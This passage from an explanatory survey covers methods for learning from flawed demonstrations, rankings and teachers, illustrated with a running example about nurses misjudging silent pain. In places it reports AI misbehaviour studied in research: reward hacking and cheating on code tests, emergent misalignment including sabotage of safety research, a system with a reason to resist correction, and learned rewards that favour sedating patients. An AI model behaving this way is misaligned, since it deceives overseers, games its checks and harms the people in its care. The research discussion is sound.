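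The researchers tested six simulated demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, cloning scored 1,342, ILEED 1,428 and LEOS-IL 6,085. The good policy scored 6,766 and the mediocre one 1,266. In a second test, where no demonstrator acted well more than 15% of the time, LEOS-IL still scored 5,932. These results are impressive, but the researchers set the share of data that the method treats as good to the true average, which a hospital would not know. In the second test the true share was 10%, and the score fell to 3,663 with a setting of 15% and to 1,756 with 20%.

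The good demonstrators in this experiment never made a mistake of their own. On a hospital ward, for example, the best nurses might overlook quiet patients, while a careless temporary nurse gives painkillers to nearly everyone. Treating quiet patients would then be typical of the careless nurse, so LEOS-IL would grade it as a mistake. Asking an expert one question about groaning patients would not reveal the problem.

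### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Weighting can at best recover the good behaviour already in the data. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method designed to outperform the demonstrations. Someone first ranks the demonstrations. A network then learns a reward function that gives better demonstrations a higher total reward, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips. Finally, reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that maximises this reward. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, whereas T-REX only needs one that ranks them correctly. If faster runs rank higher, for example, the learned reward may keep rising for runs faster than any in the data.

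With 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, T-REX's best of three training runs beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. The exception was Hero, where T-REX scored zero although one demonstration had reached 13,235. In Pong, T-REX did slightly better than the best demonstration, but the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

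On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated having about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The researchers also paid people to compare the Atari demonstrations, collected six answers for each pair and kept the most common one. Between 63% and 88% of the resulting comparisons were right, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Unlike the weighting methods, T-REX could correct a mistake that even the best nurses make, because it extrapolates beyond the demonstrations. Suppose three nurses fail to treat 95%, 90% and 80% of the patients who are in pain but quiet, and a doctor with a reliable test ranks their shifts by how much pain remained. The learned reward can then favour treating all of these patients, although no nurse did. But T-REX also extrapolates from a flawed ranking. If the person who ranks the shifts judges pain by groans, the reward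 may favour a silent ward, and a system that maximises it might sedate people. Similarly, the evaluators of the robot hand would have ranked an empty grip that hid the ball above a visible near miss.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) presents D-REX, a method that removes the need for a person to rank the demonstrations.

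1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing more and more of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and optimise it.

D-REX needs a safe place to run noisy policies, and it assumes that the demonstrators do better than chance and that adding noise worsens performance. Brown and colleagues report that it could significantly surpass the demonstrators on simulated robots and Atari games. In our nurse example, it would give the following rankings.

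| Share of random actions | Groaning patients treated | Quiet patients in pain left untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ranked best) | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 100% (ranked worst) | 50% | 50% |

Treating groaning patients becomes less common as noise increases, so D-REX learns to value it and removes the nurse's random slips. But leaving quiet patients untreated becomes less common at the same rate, so D-REX learns to value that too. It learns to value anything the demonstrators do more often than chance, whether or not it is right.

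Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learned reward is sure to beat the demonstrator. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ a measure of how far the learner's behaviour is from optimal. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible result must exceed

$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

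Bad demonstrators are therefore easier to beat. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\Phi = 0$, so the best possible total is at most 100. If the reward is never off by more than 0.01, the learner is guaranteed to beat any demonstrator who falls short of the best possible total by more than 2. If the reward is off by 0.5 in even one kind of state, the shortfall would have to exceed 100, which is impossible. A systematic mistake of that size about a rare kind of patient would void the guarantee.

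### Marking the faulty parts

A single score or rank for a whole demonstration gives little information about where it went wrong. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the moments when people correct themselves. For example, someone steering a robot arm may grasp a block badly, notice and try again. An annotator marks only the moment when the correction starts. A network then learns to score each frame by how well the task is going. Away from corrections, it is trained to score later frames of a successful recording higher than earlier ones. Around a correction, it is trained to lower the score as the mistake develops and raise it again afterwards.

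To train the robot, the researchers cut the recordings into short stretches and weighted each by the change *r* in this score. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of such changes, the weight is

$$\frac{r - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},$$

limited to between 0 and 1. A stretch of average progress has a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations below average has none. The robot thus learns the recovery without learning the fumble that preceded it.

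Qin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, such as folding a towel and opening a drawer, with 20 attempts at each. Plain cloning succeeded in 41% of attempts, a method that assumed steady progress in 63%, and the new method in 80%. The steady-progress method gave stretches with known mistakes an average weight of 0.54, compared with 0.11 for the new method. The sample is small, but the improvement appeared in all four tasks.

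People correct only the mistakes they notice. If the nurse gives a groaning patient too little and comes back with more, the record contains a correction to learn from. If the nurse gives a quiet patient too little, she never comes back, and the record looks as if the round went smoothly.

In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attach a comment to every action, describing how far the task has got, whether the action is good and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict these comments, and training penalizes the policy when its action would make the comment on the expert's action less likely. On a task of pushing two blocks to two targets, the method raised cloning's success rate from 34.4% to 47.2%, and a stronger, diffusion-based policy's from 83.6% to 88.0%. On a task of putting a lid on a box,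 cloning improved from 54.8% to 80.4%.

Language itself may matter less than the information it carries. When the researchers replaced the sentences with fixed categories, success on the lid task was 82.0%, but it was only 63.6% when they reduced each comment to a single number. The comments also had to be accurate. The researchers generated them from hand-written rules about things like the distance to an object. When OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, wrote them instead, success on the lid task fell to 55.2%, about the same as when the researchers shuffled the comments at random. Newer models may do better. But whoever writes the rules decides what counts as a mistake, and someone who equates silence with comfort would write a rule that counts the nurse's passing by as good care.

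Demonstrations can also be good at one level of detail and bad at another. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn from such demonstrations. A diffusion policy learns by restoring recorded movements that have been blurred with random noise. Under heavy noise, only the overall plan is visible, such as which block goes into which bin. The plan is already clear under light noise, so the network learns the fine movements there. The method uses good data at every noise level, but poor data only at levels where it agrees with the good data.

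In their clearest test, the researchers gave a robot the task of sorting blocks into two bins by colour. They had 50 correct demonstrations and 200 in which every block went into the wrong bin.

| Use of the wrong-bin demonstrations | Blocks placed in a bin | Placed blocks in the right bin | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| At all noise levels | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
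| Only under light noise | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

The robot learned how to grasp from people who sorted wrongly, and how to sort from the rest. Wei and colleagues then used Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings of uneven quality, to supplement 35 demonstrations of building a block tower. The robot's towers were up to 33% taller than with ordinary mixing of the data, and up to 84% taller than without the extra recordings, over 20 trials per policy.

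A hospital could use the idea to learn from a nurse who injects expertly but chooses the wrong patients. But someone would have to know that the choices were wrong, because the user must specify which data are good. If the 50 trusted demonstrations had also used the wrong bins, the robot would have learned the wrong sorting.

### Training prompts that ask for the flaw

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is behavioural cloning with text, and the model learns the flaws in the examples along with their merits. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, propose adding an instruction during training that tells the model to produce the flaw. When the model later runs without that instruction, it shows the flaw less than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction.

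Tan, Woodruff and colleagues illustrate this by training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt contained "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained models on code that passed the supplied tests but failed on other inputs, using prompts that asked for such code. The models learned less of the cheating and still learned to program. The same approach worked in three other settings, including one with examples of agreeing with users who were wrong.

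Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the flaw unsurprising. Under the usual training loss, the push towards a word in the examples is proportional to $1-p$, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If the model would begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time, $1-p$ is 0.99. If the instruction raises that to 90%, $1-p$ falls to 0.1, leaving little to learn. Nothing in the prompt makes the capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

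Another possible explanation is that the model learns to show the flaw only when it sees an unusual prompt, in which case any distinctive phrase might work. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the flaw before training, the better it protects, which suggests that its content matters too.

The technique also helps explain an earlier result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user sometimes became malicious on unrelated topics. The malicious behaviour largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their model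 learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although it still cheated more than 99% of the time.

Inoculation works only if the developer can describe the flaw, so it can't prevent a model from learning mistakes that nobody has noticed. A user might also bring the flaw back by writing something close to the training instruction. The method also doesn't teach the model the correct answers. For example, a hospital training a model on the nurse's charts could add the instruction "Judge pain only by groans, grimaces and complaints" during training. Once the instruction was removed, the model would tend to judge quiet patients as it did before training. That would be an improvement if the model had already learned from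 medical texts that people can suffer in silence, but if those texts contained the nurse's mistake, the model would still make it.

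## Learners that treat what they were taught as open to correction

To catch flaws that no developer has noticed, a learner would have to treat what it was taught as possibly mistaken and keep revising it as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky (2001) proposed such a design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and named it *external reference semantics*. The learner's goal refers to something outside the learner, and its stored description of the goal is a hypothesis about that thing. Teachers know something about that thing, so the learner treats what they say as evidence, as a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of fever.

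Suppose a hospital system is meant to provide good care, and its memory describes good care as relieving patients who groan. If its goal is to satisfy whatever description is in memory, it can succeed by replacing that description with an easier one, such as keeping the lights on. If its goal is the present description, it has no reason to replace it, but it does have a reason to resist correction, because by that description a future in which it keeps relieving patients who groan is better than one in which somebody has changed its goal. Under external reference semantics, the goal is good care, and the description is the system's best guess at what that is. A correction then makes success more likely, so the system has a reason to accept corrections and even to ask for them.

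Yudkowsky illustrates the value of asking with an AI that is unsure which of two goals is right. It has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks its programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so asking is worthwhile even though the AI has no idea what the answer will be.

### How much a teacher's word is worth

In his main example, Yudkowsky imagines 100,000 possible worlds in which an AI is considering an act. The act is good ("Friendly", in his terms) in 90,000 worlds and bad in the other 10,000. A programmer may call the act good, call it bad or say nothing.

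| What the programmer says | Worlds where the act is good | Worlds where it is bad | Resulting probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "Bad" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

The AI starts with a 90% probability that the act is good. If the programmer says "good", the probability rises to 99.86%, because the act is good in 72,000 of the 72,100 worlds where the programmer says so. Silence also raises it, to 95.24%, because this programmer is more likely to comment on bad acts than on good ones.

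Odds make the example easier to extend. The programmer calls 80% of good acts good and 1% of bad acts good, so the statement "good" has a likelihood ratio of 80. It turns prior odds of 9 to 1 into 720 to 1, which is 99.86% again. If a second programmer also calls the act good, and the two make their mistakes independently, the combined ratio is $80^2 = 6{,}400$ and the odds reach 57,600 to 1. But if the second programmer has the same misconceptions as the first and always gives the same verdict, the AI learns nothing more from the second, and the ratio is still 80.

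Most groups of teachers fall somewhere in between. Suppose every teacher mistakes the same 0.5% of bad acts for good ones. The probability that all the teachers approve is then at least 0.005 for a bad act and at most 1 for a good one. Unanimous approval is therefore at most 1/0.005, or 200, times as likely for a good act as for a bad one, however many teachers there are.

Teachers may call some kinds of act good equally often whether or not the acts are good. The ratio is then 1, and the learner gains no information from their approval. Teacher B comes close to this with quiet patients, having left the box blank for 80 of the 100 who were in pain and all 100 who were not. A learner that knows this lowers the probability that a quiet patient is in pain only from 50% to 44% when it sees a blank box. A learner that knows only Teacher B's record for the whole ward, where 80 of 500 patients in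 pain got a blank box, lowers it to 14%. Both learners treat the chart as fallible, but the second trusts it far too much because it doesn't know which patients Teacher B tends to misjudge.

### Trust that the teachers taught

In Yudkowsky's design, the programmers are the AI's teachers, and it initially believes that their statements are reliable because they tell it so. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular, and calls the circularity "not fatal" but "both irreducible and real".

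When the programmers vouch for their own reliability, their claim is circular but may still be true, and the AI can partly check it. If they say that they are 99% sure of each of 100 statements, and the AI finds that only 95 are true, it can start to treat "99%" as 95%. Independent reasons for doubt also limit how far the AI can trust them. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI reads about human nature on the internet and concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers vastly overrate their own reliability. Nothing they say can then raise its confidence in their statements above 99.8%, because overconfident programmers would say the same things.

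An AI that finds its programmers were wrong about one question can still use the checking methods they taught it, but only if whatever misled them about the question did not also corrupt those methods. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a deliberate lie, because liars would also tamper with the methods that could expose the lie. An honest misconception can have the same effect. For example, a nurse who believes that people in pain make a noise will fill in some charts wrongly, and may also recommend checking charts by listening for groans.

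An AI can also look for statements that don't fit the others. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic controller whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each vehicle should travel at 40 miles per hour. After thousands of vehicles, they say that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39. If the AI assumes that the statements have a common source, it has some reason to suspect that 39 is a mistake. This method could help with random errors, but on Teacher B's charts it would lead the AI to doubt the 20 correct ticks for quiet patients, as RE-PO's weighting could.

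Yudkowsky also warns that attaching adjustable probabilities to goals is not enough. If the programmers change the probabilities by typing, and the AI treats the result as correct by definition, then its real goal is to get them to type certain things. An ordinary reward model has a similar weakness, because new ratings change it but its training does not distinguish between what deserves a high rating and what gets one. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, shows that the danger is greater when an agent learns its reward function while already acting on it, because the agent may steer its learning towards a reward that is easier to get.

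### Learning normativity

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski wants machines to learn "normativity", meaning correct behaviour, even though no source of information about it is entirely reliable. Demonstrations can be imperfect, instructions can be wrong, reward signals can be corrupt, and even dictionaries can contain spelling errors.

The main example is learning a language. A child hears plenty of mistakes and mostly learns not to repeat them, even though nobody can state all the rules of grammar and the rules people can state have exceptions. What people usually say and a competent speaker's judgment of a sentence are both good evidence of correct usage, but neither defines it. Demski contrasts this with GPT models, which learn to reproduce the text people write. People sometimes use a language better than those who taught them, so it must be possible to learn from a flawed teacher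 without inheriting all the flaws.

Many learners already allow for uncertain feedback by giving doubtful labels less weight, using a formula the designer chose. Demski also wants feedback to be *reinterpretable*, so that the learner can revise the formula. For example, a system might begin by taking people's statements literally and later learn to infer why they said one thing and not another. It would then reinterpret what they had told it before.

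To revise its interpretation, the learner needs a standard for judging interpretations, and that standard may also be wrong. It could learn the standard, but then it would need a way to judge that learning, and so on without end. Demski proposes learning at every level together, so that lessons from one level carry over to the others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is as useful for working out how a nurse judges patients as for working out which patients are in pain.

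People should also be able to criticise a system's reasoning as well as its answers. The advice "don't judge pain by noise" is useful even when nobody knows which answers were wrong. But the learner has to generalise from such advice. Suppose it gives 50% probability to the rule that patients are in pain if they groan, 49% to the rule that they are in pain if they groan or grimace, and 1% to a rule that identifies pain correctly. If a doctor rejects the groaning rule and the learner simply deletes it and rescales the others, the nearly identical rule about groans and grimaces rises to 98%. Demski wants the learner to distrust similar rules as well.

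Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* continues the project, and one of its later posts argues that feedback on hypotheses is necessary for safety, though not sufficient. The hypothesis that good behaviour is whatever the trainers will reward fits every reward they give, so rewards alone can never rule it out, but a trainer can do so by objecting to it directly.

Demski sketched an implementation based on *quantilizers*, systems that choose at random from the best few per cent of a fairly safe set of options instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer needs a way to value options, a safe set to choose from and a setting for how selective to be. In the sketch, other quantilizers choose all of these, and further quantilizers choose theirs, until another round would make no difference. Demski acknowledges that this falls short of the goal. The system cannot reinterpret feedback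 that has already changed it, and a harmful component in an early round could plant flaws in later rounds and disappear before anyone could object to it.

Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman raise other objections to the agenda in a review. They point out that language has no single standard of correctness, since journalists and novelists, for example, follow different norms about facts. They also argue that a learner that evaluates its own learning depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and that two such learners might never agree. This second objection seems more serious when the teacher is mistaken. A learner that starts with the nurse's belief about noise may dismiss reports of silent pain as unreliable, and then approve of its own reasons for dismissing them.

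Another critic doubted that people can give good feedback on such abstract matters, but they can give at least some. Demski mentions the story that judges are harsher just before lunch, and most people would regard this as a fault in the judges. A system that learned only from the judges' verdicts would not learn that it is a fault.

The same critic raised a problem about the order in which feedback arrives. If early feedback affects how the learner interprets later feedback, an early mistake could become permanent. If the order makes no difference, it is hard to see how the learner's interpretation can improve. Demski proposed keeping all the feedback in one pool and going through it repeatedly. The learner first interprets everything naively, uses what it learns to form a better way of interpreting feedback, and then reinterprets the whole pool.

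On the ward, the pool might contain Teacher B's charts and a doctor's remark that this nurse overlooks four in five quiet patients in pain. On the first pass, the learner uses the ward-wide record to interpret a quiet patient's blank box and estimates a 14% probability of pain. On the second pass, it takes the remark into account and raises its estimate for the same box to 44%. If the pool contained only the charts, the learner would have no new information for a second pass.

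### Assuming that the teacher wants to be understood

Wentworth suggested giving the learner a more specific starting point, a *communication prior*, which is the assumption that someone chose their words to convey something. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* introduces it with a game in which Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and may send Bob one of three messages to tell him which one she has.

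| Message | What Bob infers if he takes it literally | What he infers if Alice chose it to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, equally likely | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, equally likely | Square |

If Alice had the circle, "round" would have identified it at once, so "red" must mean the triangle. The remark about the pipe is then left for the square. To write this as a formula, let $P_0(X \mid M)$ be the probability that Bob gives to object *X* if he takes message *M* literally. He then updates in rounds:

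$$P_{k+1}(X \mid M) \;\propto\; P\big(M \text{ maximises } P_k(X \mid M) \,\big|\, X\big)\; P_0(X \mid M).$$

The first factor removes any object for which, judging by the previous round, Alice had a better message. In this game, Bob's conclusions stop changing after one round.

An AI could treat a command, or even its own source code, as a message from people who wanted something and may have expressed it badly. Researchers have already tried something similar with reward functions. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) describes inverse reward design, a method that estimates how uncertain the meaning of a designer's reward function is instead of taking the function literally. Wentworth hopes for a "basin of convergence", a range of starting points close enough to the truth that the AI can correct the remaining errors, including errors in its model of people.

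*Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* concedes that this solves almost none of the core problems. The AI still needs a way to refer to human values and a good enough model of people, who choose their words less carefully than Alice does. Demski objected that the learner might never get beyond the model of communication its designers gave it, and Wentworth largely agreed. More than one code also fits the messages' literal meanings, so Bob can go wrong if he assumes a different code from Alice's.

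A communication prior corrects for what people express badly, but the nurse who left the box blank expressed an opinion clearly. The learner correctly understands the nurse to mean that the patient is not in pain, but the nurse is wrong. The prior would be more useful if the nurse had told the system to bring painkillers to anyone who groans. By inferring why someone would give that instruction, the system might work out that the nurse wanted to relieve pain.

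Reading too much into a teacher's behaviour can also do harm. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person who shows a robot the way to a goal, while the robot tries to work out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who just wants to get there is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while someone trying to teach the robot always takes the grass, to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes the person is just walking puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third, whereas one that assumes the person is teaching rules it out.

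Milli and Dragan prove that one of these assumptions is always safer. Let *T* stand for a person who is teaching, or a robot that expects teaching. Let *L* stand for a person who simply pursues the goal, or a robot that takes behaviour literally. If $U_{TL}$ measures how well a teaching person does with a literal robot, and the other pairs have similar names with the person's letter first, then

$$U_{TT} \ge U_{TL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LT}.$$

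The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle step assumes that a person who tries to teach the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't try. The worst combination is therefore a robot that interprets a person's behaviour as teaching when that person isn't trying to teach.

Sixty people gave demonstrations in small grid worlds, and some of them knew that a learner would see what they did. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that took behaviour at face value inferred the rewards slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of the people who were trying to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the literal model. In simulations, a mixture like this reduced the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching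 to 90%. That drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

A model that predicts people better can be worse for inferring their goals, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the boring task. Milli and Dragan show that this can happen when the model gets better at predicting behaviour that already makes the goal clear, but worse at predicting the ambiguous behaviour from which the robot has to learn.

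### An agent that questions its own reward

In 2026, Stuart Armstrong built a small agent that could notice a fault in what it had learned. It played a simple video game called "Humans", in which people fleeing danger enter from the left and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right side of the screen before they die. One key makes the person at the front drill through an obstacle. Another blows that person up, which clears some obstacles but kills anyone nearby, and a large yellow frowning face then appears to show disapproval. A yellow score bar at the top grows whenever someone gets out safely.

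A human player recorded several games, and a label marked every rescue as an increase in reward. A network learned to recognise these moments from the ten frames before and after each one, and was almost perfectly accurate on examples it had not seen. The labels were all correct but ambiguous, because the score bar grew whenever someone escaped, and the network had mostly learned to detect the growing bar. An agent trained on this reward blew everybody up, because the frowning face covered the bar with yellow, which the network scored even higher than a rescue.

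Armstrong's agent then corrected itself without further human help.

1. It collected the states that its learned reward scored highest during play and compared them with the high-reward states in the training data. A classifier told explosions from rescues almost immediately, but took longer to tell early levels of the game from later ones. The agent took this as a sign that its reward might be wrong.
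2. It trained a second reward on the original data, with the suspicious states added as examples of *low* reward. This amounts to asking what the reward would be if the first one were mistaken.
3. It trained a new policy on the second reward. This policy drilled constantly, which is close to the best strategy, and the classifier could not easily tell its high-reward states from those in the training data.

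The comparison could not prove that the first reward was wrong, since the agent might have found a clever but legitimate way to score. Armstrong therefore also tried policies that took both rewards into account. Those that maximised the worse of the two saved almost everyone. Averaging the rewards equally gave unstable results, and giving the first reward twice the weight of the second was disastrous.

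A commenter who reran the code found that the second reward corrected the agent's behaviour but still didn't capture the concept of a rescue. In edited frames where the bar grew but nobody escaped, the first reward averaged 0.578 and the second 0.597, although a reward that tracked rescues should score such frames low. When someone escaped but the bar stayed frozen, both rewards were close to zero. The result was the same with any number of negative examples up to the 720 that Armstrong had used. The commenter attributes this to the examples coming from actual play, where nobody ever escapes without the bar growing, so they could teach the network that explosions are bad but not that rescues matter and the bar doesn't.

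Counterfactual positive examples worked better. The commenter edited frames of rescues so that the bar stayed frozen, and labelled them as high reward. As few as 40 of these frames raised the score for rescues with a frozen bar above zero. They also cut the score for a growing bar without a rescue from 0.516 to 0.191, even though no frame of that kind had a negative label. Both improvements held on levels the network had not trained on.

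The experiment is about correct labels that generalise wrongly, as with the coin at the end of the level. Armstrong's method relies on the labels being correct, because it treats the high-reward states in the training data as a trustworthy standard. That would help on the ward if a system had learned to value silence and begun to sedate patients, because a ward full of sedated people would look nothing like the nurse's records. But a quiet patient lying untreated looks exactly like the records, so the comparison would not reveal the error. If the system started to treat such patients, the method might flag that as suspicious. It would probably also have missed the robot hand's trick, since the evaluators had approved clips of the empty hand in front of the ball.

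Counterfactual examples could do more about wrong labels. The nurse overlooks pain in real patients who say nothing, but would presumably agree that a patient described as in agony but lying still needs a painkiller, because the description supplies the fact that the nurse would have missed. Labels like this would separate pain from groaning, just as the edited frames separated rescues from the score bar. But someone has to think of describing such a patient, and no one would have a reason to in a hospital where everyone believes that people in pain make a noise.
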